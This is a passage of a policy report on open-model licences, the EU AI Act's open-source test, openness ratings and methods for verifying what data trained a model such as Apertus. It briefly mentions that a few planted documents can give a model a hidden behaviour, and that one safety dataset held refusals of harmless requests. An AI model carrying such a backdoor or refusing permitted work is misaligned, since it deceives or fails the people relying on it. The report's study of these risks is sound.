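The RAIL Initiative advises people whose intended use is harmless but forbidden to ask the developer for permission, and it leaves enforcement to the developer's discretion. That discretion is more troubling when the developer is a government. If Poland's digital affairs ministry released PLLuM under BLOOM's terms, it could object when someone used the model to "disparage" a minister but ignore the same treatment of the opposition. Courts would probably limit such a claim, but a state still has good reason not to give itself that power.

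Responsible-use licences also conflict with the usual meaning of open source, which includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it has practical effects where a funder or statute requires an open-source release, because a developer whose licence forbids certain uses might break the funding terms.

### The AI Act's licence test

The AI Act's open-source exemption gives developers another reason to prefer a permissive licence. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains that the licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Its examples of disqualifying terms are:

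- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on sharing the model;
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users;
- requirements to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The guidelines are less clear about forbidden uses. One paragraph says a licence should allow unrestricted use, except that it may require attribution and sharing under the same or comparable terms. A later paragraph permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". Such terms must be proportionate to the risk, be based on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular users. The later paragraph is presumably an exception to the earlier one.

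Apache 2.0 easily passes this test, but Llama 3.3's licence fails it. According to KittyhawkAI's *License summary*, a service that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate agreement with Meta. Very few companies are that large, but the clause is almost identical to the Commission's own example. Llama 4's licence also excludes people and companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models, and the Commission does not accept access rules that discriminate by country of origin.

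BLOOM's licence is harder to judge. Its bans on exploiting children and on illegal discrimination are clearly about safety or fundamental rights, but its duty to label all machine-written text is not limited to serious risks, and its ban on medical advice covers even a suggestion to rest a sprained ankle. The guidelines do not say whether one excessive restriction disqualifies the whole licence. The natural reading is that it does, since the Commission refuses the exemption if any of the basic rights is missing. A developer reusing BLOOM's list would therefore be safer shortening it.

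A public project that lost the exemption would mainly face extra paperwork, and a fully open project has already published much of the required information. The Act therefore makes licence restrictions somewhat more burdensome, but a developer who thinks they prevent real harm can still reasonably include them.

### Public projects with mixed terms

GPT-NL restricts its model mainly for reasons other than safety. TNO's *GPT‑NL* describes a "controlled licence" for the weights, which lets the team know who uses the model and tell them about changes, for example after a supplier withdraws its data. This partly solves the tracking problem that makes responsible-use licences hard to enforce. However, nobody can simply download the model and start work.

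GPT-NL's licensing also fails the licence test because research use is free but business use is paid. The European Commission gives that arrangement as an example of monetisation. No public copy of GPT-NL's two licences has been found, so it is unclear whether they also forbid harmful uses.

Norway may be moving towards restrictions as well. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (June 2026) is a template that allows free use but has four conditions that users must pass on. The most unusual one bars anyone from using a model to run a service whose main purpose is to summarise or replace the press publications in the model's training data, unless the copyright holders agree. This could help the library persuade publishers to let it use their text, after some Norwegian rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their work. It is unclear whether the library has released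 a model under the licence yet.

The newspaper clause would probably fail the Commission's test, because it protects publishers' income rather than public safety. A second condition forbids using the model "to intentionally recreate material from training data". This may do more harm than the library intended, because researchers do this when they test for memorisation. The Apertus team's test on Gutenberg passages would break such a rule, and the template has no exception for research.

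The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-funded research institute in Abu Dhabi, has changed its licence terms several times. In May 2023 it released Falcon 40B under a licence that required users to pay 10% of commercial revenue above $1 million, then switched to Apache 2.0 within days. That September it released the larger Falcon 180B under a new licence with an acceptable use policy. This licence allowed most commercial use but required permission to offer the model as a hosted service. Later Falcon models have had a licence based on Apache 2.0, again with a use policy. The changes show that a state funder doesn't necessarily want the most permissive terms, and that the licence for one version doesn't reliably indicate the terms of the next.

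BLOOM's restrictions were meant to protect the public. Apertus adds a use policy to Apache 2.0, but the clauses quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum mostly protect the universities, for example against third-party claims. The policy also doesn't apply to people who get a redistributed copy. A responsible-use licence would cover them because it requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass the terms on.

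Swiss AI still asks people to accept a use policy before downloading Apertus 1.5, but by July 2026 its page for the first version apparently had no such prompt. The difference matters little for safety if the policy is mainly about liability. It could matter under the AI Act, because a promise by users to cover the universities' legal costs is hard to describe as a safety-oriented term.

### How do private licences compare?

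Private developers use the whole range of licence terms, and some use different terms for different models. The table's last column shows only whether the licence meets the Commission's test. To be exempt, a model also has to meet the other conditions, such as being below the systemic-risk threshold.

| Model | Main terms | Does the licence pass? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Apache 2.0, plus a promise to obey the law | Probably |
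| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | MIT | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral, 2023) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | Research and non-commercial use, unless the user buys a licence | No |
| Gemma 2 (Google, 2024) | Google's own terms, with a list of prohibited uses | Uncertain |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, 2024) | Separate agreement above 100 million monthly users | No |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta, 2024) | Separate agreement above 700 million monthly users, plus a use policy | No |
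| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | 13 forbidden uses | Uncertain |
| Falcon 180B (TII, 2023) | Permission needed for hosted services, plus a use policy | No |
| GPT-NL (TNO, 2026) | Free for research, paid for business | No |

In its policy for gpt-oss, OpenAI asks users only to comply with the law. One contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum liked the policy's simplicity but thought even this requirement unnecessary, since the law applies anyway. OpenAI evidently relied on its pre-release tests, not the licence, to decide that the model was safe enough to publish.

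Chinese developers differ on use restrictions. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 under the MIT licence the following month. Alibaba has used Apache 2.0 for most of its Qwen models, while Tencent and MiniMax have restricted how their models may be used. Not every developer has moved towards permissive terms. McDuff and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's developers dropped their use restrictions and later brought them back.

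Strong models are already available under MIT and Apache 2.0, which weakens the case for restricting an ordinary public model. Even a scammer who obeyed licences could use DeepSeek R1 instead, while a ban on medical advice may put off a hospital that wanted the public model. Restrictions are more likely to work when a model offers something its rivals lack. Norway's library has one of the few large collections of Norwegian newspapers, and a company that wants a model trained on them can't easily get one elsewhere. A ban on propaganda could work for the same reason on a model that writes unusually good Romansh.

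## How do openness indices rate public and commercial models?

Several outside groups publish ratings of how open AI models are. A model's licence is one of the things considered, but the groups differ in what they count. Apertus does well in all the ratings that include it, while a commercial model such as Google's Gemma 3 can rank near the top of one list and well down another.

### What the indices count

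Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintain the European Open Source AI Index with help from volunteers. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), compare openness to press freedom, which has several parts and comes in degrees, so they mark each of 14 criteria as open, partial or closed. Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, a copy of the project's instructions, lists five criteria for availability (data, weights and training code), six for documentation, such as a research paper or a datasheet on the training data, and three for access.

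Licences are only one of the 14 criteria, and safety is not among them. BLOOMZ, an instruction-following version of BLOOM, ranks third even though its licence forbids 13 uses. The index's team also takes sides in debates about openness. It has accused Mistral of "open-washing" (calling a model open source when only the weights are open) and cited Apertus as a better example.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies by what they disclose about their main model. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of them about data. Others cover computing, risk evaluations, usage policies and effects on society, so safety reporting counts for more than in the other indices. The 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30.

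Transparency in this sense differs from openness, since Writer, whose main model is closed, was among the top three. The score also depends partly on effort. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 index and the researchers had to compile the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Those seven scored considerably higher.

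No public project was among the 13, but Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the 24 indicators about pretraining to 41 model releases, including Apertus. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every answer. Some criteria are strict. None of the 41 releases got credit for giving outsiders access to the data, although anyone can download the data for several of them. The criterion apparently requires the developer to name an independent organisation that has access.

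Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, puts the most emphasis on licences. Its staff award up to 18 points and convert the total to a score out of 100. The *Openness Index Methodology* allots nine of the points to the licences on the weights, data and training code. The other nine are for access to the weights and data and for describing the method.

Apertus and the OLMo models are among 14 models that tie for first place in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, with 16 of 18 points, or 89 out of 100. They lose two points because their data licences require attribution. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is next with 83. Its licences earn as many points as those of Apertus, but it loses one more point because Nvidia shared much but not all of its data.

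A Linux Foundation group published the Model Openness Framework in 2024. It sorts models into three classes instead of giving them a score, and developers normally assess their own models. The lowest class requires the weights and basic documentation, the middle class adds code, and the top class adds the training data. A model must meet all of a class's requirements. Soofi S would presumably miss the top class because its training data includes a licensed newspaper archive, even though Droste and colleagues publish the number of tokens from each source, the training logs and the hours of computing used.

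### Current scores

The European list has 123 entries, which seem to run from most to least open. The public page shows no scores, but long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many neighbouring models are tied. For example, Salamandra is 35th, in one such stretch from 32nd to 41st. Apertus may be tied for first place with YuLan-Mini, a model from a public university in Beijing.

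The table compares these positions with two other ratings. The last column gives the transparency score from MÖVE, a German public-sector benchmark. Some rows combine different versions or sizes of a model, and a dash means no score was found.

| Model | Developer or main backer | European index (place out of 123) | Islam and Zaman (out of 24) | MÖVE (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 2 | 15 | 38 |
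| BLOOM | BigScience, on a French public supercomputer | 3 | 14 | – |
| EuroLLM | EU-funded group | 14 | – | Below 31 |
| Teuken 7B | German economics ministry | 23 | – | Below 31 |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 35 | – | – |
| Falcon H1 | TII, funded by Abu Dhabi | 84 | 6 | – |
| OLMo 3 | Ai2, a non-profit | 4 | 17 | – |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face, a company | 5 | – | – |
| Baguettotron | Pleias, a company | 50 | – | – |
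| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 61 | – | 31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 83 | 4 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 89 | 8 | Below 31 |

These ratings of Apertus are for the 2025 version. The European index still listed that version in late August 2026, a month after Apertus 1.5 came out. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in 24 cases and found that the newer one was less transparent in 11. AIAL's grade for the Apertus training summary also fell between the two versions, so the older scores may not hold for the current models.

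### The German public-sector benchmark

Bundesdruckerei, the German government's security printing company, developed MÖVE to help public offices choose a language model. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tests 39 models on administrative tasks such as summarising documents, and on matters such as energy use and political values. It rates transparency separately, so a model rated as transparent can still write poor summaries.

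The team asked 21 questions about each model. It took 20 from the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice and added one on whether the developer had signed the Code. Each answer scored 0 for no information, 1 for partial information or 2 for clear, verifiable information. The team's only sources were developers' websites, model descriptions and technical papers.

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points | Average share earned |
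|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the model | 4 | 8 | 93.6% |
| Architecture and size | 3 | 6 | 97.0% |
| Distribution and licences | 3 | 6 | 81.2% |
| Intended and forbidden uses | 3 | 6 | 54.3% |
| Training and data | 4 | 8 | 48.4% |
| Computing and energy | 3 | 6 | 11.5% |
| Signing the Code of Practice | 1 | 2 | 46% |

Apertus 70B came first with 38 points, and Apertus 8B was second with 32. Eight models tied for third with 31: Gemma 3 27B, two Gemma 2 models, both sizes of gpt-oss, two small Llama 3.2 models and Microsoft's Phi-4. The average was 26.9, and the lowest score was 18.

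A developer can get a high score without being very open. Stating a model's name, release date, design and size is worth up to 14 points, and the average model gets about 13. For the licence question, developers only have to link to the licence, so a restrictive one can score as high as Apache 2.0. For the data questions, they have to describe how they chose and cleaned their text, but not publish it. Developers fully described how they selected their data for only 7 of the 39 models. Phi-4 tied for third place even though AIAL gave its training summary a D for transparency.

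The question about the Code gives signatories two points, which also affects the comparison between companies. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3. Dalerci and colleagues attribute this difference almost entirely to better documentation of intended uses, but on the other 20 questions the signatories average 25.6, slightly less than the non-signatories.

### Why do the two Apertus models differ by six points?

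The gap between the two Apertus models' scores is unexpected, because Swiss AI released them together and described them in the same technical report. The two sizes of gpt-oss, for example, scored nearly the same. Dalerci and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but their other results rule out some explanations.

Swiss AI has not signed the Code, so neither model could score more than 40, and Apertus 70B lost only two other points. It may have lost them on a question about the kinds of AI systems a model is suited to, on which 38 of the 39 models scored zero. If Apertus 70B was one of the 38, it got full marks on the remaining 19 questions, including all six points for computing and energy. If the smaller model lost those six points but otherwise matched Apertus 70B, it would score exactly 32.

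This could happen if the raters found training figures for the larger model only. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do give a figure for the 70B model's training compute. The gap would then follow from the rules, but it would tell a public office very little, because anyone can estimate the missing compute figure from the model's size and training data:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23.

Alternatively, Apertus 70B may have been the only model to score points on the question about suitable systems. That would look more like inconsistent scoring, because the raters would have given the 8B model no points on that question even though the two models share a technical report.

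A similar gap appears in Google's results. Gemma 3 4B scored below 31, even though it shares a technical report with Gemma 3 27B.

Two team members rated each model independently, and the team then had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers. Claude's scores differed from the human ratings on 27.4% of the answers (about 224 of 819). A team member reviewed these cases and corrected some of the scores. This check is sensible, but the number of differences suggests that many questions leave room for judgement.

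The six-point gap is larger than the difference between the score for joint third place and the average model's score. Apertus 70B's lead over the commercial models is probably too large to be a scoring artifact, but Apertus 8B's one-point lead over them means very little.

### One model in three ratings

Gemma 3 27B ranks joint third of 39 in MÖVE but 83rd of 123 in the European index. The Gemma 3 family scores 4 out of 24 in Islam and Zaman's audit, which puts it joint 32nd of 41. The facts are the same in each case. Google published the weights, a detailed description and a list of prohibited uses, but not the training data.

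MÖVE gives Gemma points for the description and the list of uses, and two more because Google signed the Code. Gemma can't meet the European index's criteria for open data and training code. Islam and Zaman's audit is stricter still about what counts as disclosure. It covers only pretraining, so Gemma 3 gets no credit for information about how people may use the model.

The ratings of IBM's Granite models differ even more, although they cover different versions. Granite 3.3 earned IBM its record 95 points for transparency, while the European index ranks the Granite family, represented by version 4.0, 71st. A public office that wants good documentation from its supplier could reasonably prefer the first rating, while the second is more useful to researchers who want to retrain a model or study its data.

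### Does public funding predict openness?

Public models do fairly well in the European index. YuLan-Mini, Apertus and BLOOMZ take the first three places, and EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra are in the top 35. Most models from the largest AI companies are below 60th place. However, the list includes only models whose developers describe them as open, so it is not a representative sample of either group.

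The exceptions suggest that a developer's purpose matters more for openness than its source of funding. OLMo, from a non-profit, and SmolLM3, from a company, are close behind the leaders. The chipmaker AMD is 11th with Instella. Cerebras-GPT, whose developer also makes AI chips, got the highest score, 18, in Islam and Zaman's audit. Hugging Face, AMD and Cerebras earn most of their money from other products and services, so they probably lose little by giving a model away with its data and code, while a company that sells access to its models has more to lose.

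Abu Dhabi's government backs developers whose models differ widely in openness. TII's Falcon ranks 84th in the European index, just below Gemma. K2, from a research institute at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the same government founded, ranks 13th. In the audit, the latest K2 scored 15 and the latest Falcon scored 6. State backing can't explain the difference, since both projects have it.

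Publicly funded models do less well in MÖVE. Apart from Apertus, the sample included two EuroLLM models and Teuken, and all three scored below the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. Dalerci and colleagues also found that smaller providers, such as research groups and start-ups, averaged 25.3 points, compared with 27.6 for large companies. Without the two Apertus models, the smaller providers' average would be about 23.4. Some of these providers only adapt other developers' models and can't document the original training, which lowers the average.

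GPT-NL is publicly funded but not in the European index. Its developers have published most of their training data but restrict access to the model. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 but disclosed very little else (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Under Artificial Analysis' system, GPT-NL would score higher on data and gpt-oss higher on availability, but a single total would not show this difference.

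### Lawful data and safe models

None of the indices measures whether a developer had the right to use its training data, so listing the sources earns points whether or not they were legal. Cerebras trained its top-scoring model on the Pile, a public dataset that included Books3, a collection of pirated books. The non-profit EleutherAI trained Pythia and GPT-NeoX on the same dataset, and both scored higher than Apertus in Islam and Zaman's audit. Pleias avoids unlicensed text, but its Baguettotron is only 50th in the European index.

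The indices also don't measure what unsuitable data remains after a developer's filtering. MÖVE's criteria include a description of measures against such data, including personal data that a developer may not lawfully use. Swiss AI can clearly describe its filter for email addresses and bank account numbers, but people's names and illnesses remain in the text.

The indices also mostly leave out safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies credit for disclosing risk evaluations, even if the results are bad. The European index gives OpenAI no credit for its unusually demanding tests of gpt-oss. It ranks Teuken 38 places higher than gpt-oss, although Teuken carried out about 45% of the harmful requests in the Swiss team's HarmBench comparison. Bundesdruckerei's *Find the right language model with MÖVE* announces a security rating, which the company is developing with Germany's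 cybersecurity agency. Until it is ready, a public office that uses MÖVE to choose a model will need to get its safety evidence elsewhere.

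## Can outsiders check that the conditions were met?

The openness indices give developers higher scores for publishing their data and code, but they don't test whether the developers trained the model on that data. Among the public projects, Apertus is probably the easiest to check. EPFL writes that readers can trace every claim in the Apertus 1.5 report to something the team has released. One of those claims is that the training data leave out sites whose owners opted out.

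### Following one claim

Suppose a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, and its owner wants to confirm that Apertus didn't train on pages from its site. The owner would have to:

1. rerun the team's filter and confirm that it removes the newspaper;
2. rebuild the training data and search them for the newspaper's web address;
3. establish that the released weights came from those data and nothing else.

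Rerunning the filter is fairly easy because the team publishes its data preparation scripts. The owner would need the robots.txt rules from January 2025, which may differ from the current ones.

Rebuilding the data takes more work. EPFL maintains a public list of the datasets, with their versions and licences, but other organisations host most of them. Zingg and colleagues point out that such data can change or disappear, as happened to a collection of books in the RedPajama dataset. The Swiss team had to rebuild some of its own data during the project, after an automatic clean-up policy on the Alps supercomputer deleted part of the processed text. It could do so because it had a script for regenerating every dataset.

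The owner could search the data with existing tools. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2 in four languages, and most searches took milliseconds. A larger project, *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), covers 8.6 trillion of the first Apertus version's 15.2 trillion tokens, and its code is open. Finding a single page from the newspaper's own site would show that the filter had failed. If the owner found nothing, the filter might still have failed, because 43% of the data would be unsearched.

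Some images can't be checked at all, because EPFL could apply its list of blocked sites only where a dataset records the page where an image appeared. For datasets that list only an image host's address or the name of another dataset, the team notes that filtering is "not technically available". The team also rejected a stricter rule for MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only images from sites whose robots.txt files were already in its database would have removed about 96% of the collection, compared with about 2% under the rule it used.

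A search would also miss anything that reached Apertus through other models. The team used Kimi, Qwen and Gemma models to write some of the worked reasoning for post-training. The training data for those models are closed and may include the newspaper. The reasoning is mostly about mathematics and following instructions, so it probably contains little of the newspaper's writing.

### Did the published data produce the weights?

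A sceptic can often check open-source software by rebuilding the program from its published code and comparing the result bit by bit with the distributed copy. This rarely works for a language model, because training the same model twice on the same data normally gives slightly different weights.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. Each training step builds on the last, so small differences accumulate.

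Even if a training run could be repeated exactly, few outsiders could afford to do it. Training Soofi S took about 253,000 GPU hours, according to Droste and colleagues. At an assumed price of €3 an hour, repeating the run would cost about €760,000.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer. They argue that inspecting the data doesn't solve the problem, because the data are too large to examine in depth and a few harmful documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. If someone found those documents, the developer could plausibly say that a stranger had put them on the web. All four researchers work at ETH Zurich, which co-develops Apertus, and Tramèr advised the team on the first version. Their employer would presumably prefer the opposite conclusion, so the connection is no reason to discount their argument.

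Apertus 1.5 shows that the data developers plan to use and the data they train on can differ without any dishonesty. In its first attempt at the 8B model, the team unknowingly left out the high-quality English web text, mathematics and code, because the files were scattered across personal directories and nobody had a complete list. The team noticed that the model was getting worse at text, discarded the run and started again. Near the end of the 70B model's main training, some datasets ran out and the mixture drifted from the planned proportions. Outsiders know about these problems only because EPFL reported them.

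### Ways to prove how a model was trained

Several methods could link a model's weights to its training data, but no public project in Europe is known to have used one for a large model.

In **proof of learning**, developers record which data they used at each step and regularly save the weights. A checker then replays selected steps, as *OVIG* (2026) explains. Because an honest replay on different hardware gives slightly different weights, the checker has to accept small discrepancies, which leaves room for forgery. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on. With Apertus's published checkpoints, an outsider can do a rough version of this check by repeating part of the training and seeing whether the result is close to the published weights.

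**Verifiable training** removes the discrepancies by making every machine do the arithmetic in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn trained this way. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the published result. The paper's speed figures suggest that a single data-centre GPU would need about 15 minutes per step, and well over two years for the roughly 85,000 steps in the run. The researchers therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each, but any step that nobody replays remains unverified.

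The method made training about five times slower than a well-optimised run. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used about a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used for a model of similar size, and Gensyn's model scored worse. A public project would find such a slowdown hard to accept. EPFL, for example, had already halved the planned additional training of its 70B model to free computing time for the next Apertus.

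Zero-knowledge proofs would let developers prove mathematically that they had followed a procedure without revealing the data, but they are far too slow at present. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and the larger Apertus model has 7,000 times as many.

**Attested training** runs the training code in a protected part of a chip. The chip signs a report that identifies the code, the data and the resulting weights, and outsiders can compare this report with what the developer published. They must trust the chip's manufacturer and that nobody has broken the protection. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only for small models and for adapting existing ones, although newer GPUs with similar protection may remove that limit.

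Liu and Sharma's own method takes much less computing. During training, their software records compact fingerprints of the weights and the data, and replays a random sample of the updates to catch any that don't match. Afterwards, an outsider can ask whether a particular text was included or excluded, which is what the newspaper's owner wants to know. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the software slowed training by at most 19%.

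The practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it. The search finds only exact matches, so it could miss an edited copy of an article. The software has to run during training, so it can't help with models that already exist. Still, a 19% slowdown is small enough for a funder to consider requiring something similar, at least as a trial.

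Zingg and colleagues accept that better tools could change their conclusion. They think open data would become much more valuable to users if attested training became practical for the largest models, or if someone found a reliable way to scan data for hidden behaviours.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Full disclosure can also make a model less secure, according to Zingg and colleagues. Knowing the data and filters may help someone who already has the weights find weaknesses. Defenders can use the same information, and much of what researchers know about weaknesses in models comes from studying open models.

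Zingg and colleagues nevertheless think attackers benefit more. A flaw in ordinary software usually puts the people running it at risk, so they want the repaired version. But someone who uses a flawed model to harm others has good reason to keep it.

This argument is strongest for the weights, which Meta and other companies publish too. The added risk from publishing data and code is less certain, and Zingg and colleagues call for research to measure it. That uncertain risk is a weak reason for a project that already publishes its weights to keep its data secret. Zingg and colleagues also argue that if users mainly want to run and adapt a model themselves, publishing the data may bring legal risk without helping them verify much.

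### What partial checks have caught

That view gives too little credit to checks that fall short of proof. Teams that reuse open data often examine them closely, and EPFL found several problems while preparing Apertus 1.5:

- In EuroBlocks, a post-training dataset from the EuroLLM group, some answers still contained EuroLLM's name. A model trained on them might misidentify itself.
- An Nvidia safety dataset contained refusals of harmless requests and, occasionally, harmful answers to dangerous ones.
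- In PangeaInstruct, a multilingual dataset, 9,114 examples resembled questions from standard tests. The team checked 100 by hand and estimated that about 71% were real test questions in translation. Training on them would have inflated the model's scores.

Nobody outside the original teams could have found these errors in closed data. But the errors concern the data's quality more than its legality. AIAL also provided outside scrutiny when it graded the training summaries, but it checked only a form. No independent audit seems to have tested whether blocked sites are absent from the training data. Both search indexes came from people working on Apertus.

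A model's weights can provide some evidence that its developer used a particular dataset. EPFL noticed that its model sometimes repeated odd instructions, and traced them to image captions in a public dataset whose makers had left part of a prompt in the text. An outsider who saw the model repeat those instructions could be fairly confident that the dataset was in the training data. The first Apertus team also published artificial passages that it had planted in the training data for research, and outsiders may be able to use these for a similar test.

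It is much harder to show that a developer left something out. Zingg and colleagues report that tests for whether a large model trained on a given text are generally weak. Republished copies of the newspaper's stories would make the results even harder to interpret, so the newspaper's owner can't verify this last step by testing the model.

Publishing the data may also deter cheating, though Zingg and colleagues doubt that it does when detection is unlikely. But the temptation to ignore opt-outs is probably also low. A team that secretly kept the blocked sites would need a second dataset, and many colleagues would have to stay silent. EPFL names more than 100 contributors to Apertus 1.5. Fan and colleagues' small experiments also found little general benefit from including those sites. Honest mistakes are more likely than fraud, and publishing the data gives other people a chance to find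 them.

### Licensed text that outsiders can't inspect

Outsiders can't check Soofi's licensed press archive the way they can check the rest of its data. Droste and colleagues list "full data transparency" among the project's contributions, and they come close to it for most of the data. They report how often the model trained on each source and name sources they considered but rejected. For the licensed text, they provide only overall statistics.

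The public can't obtain about 1% of the mixture, most of it from this archive, but that is still about 270 billion tokens, including repeats. Nobody outside the project can search the archive for articles that a publisher had no right to license, private details about crime victims or copied test questions. The opt-out question matters less here, since the publishers presumably agreed to the use. The lack of outside access is a bigger problem for GPT-NL, because a greater share of its data is licensed.

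A funder may therefore have to choose between paying publishers for their text and letting everyone inspect it. The OpenEuroLLM call's requirement to publish training data would apparently rule out an archive like Soofi's. A call could instead exempt licensed text and require another kind of check.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one possible method, ZkAudit. A developer first commits to a fixed dataset and set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data without seeing them. This would suit a newspaper archive well, but it depends on zero-knowledge proofs, which still require too much computation for large models.

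A confidential inspection would be more practical for now. Zingg and colleagues note that even the developer of a closed model can give a government or an outside auditor private access to its data. For Soofi, an inspector the publishers trust, such as a national library, could search the archive and publish its findings but not the articles. The public would have to trust the inspector, and the inspector still could not prove that the weights came from the archive.
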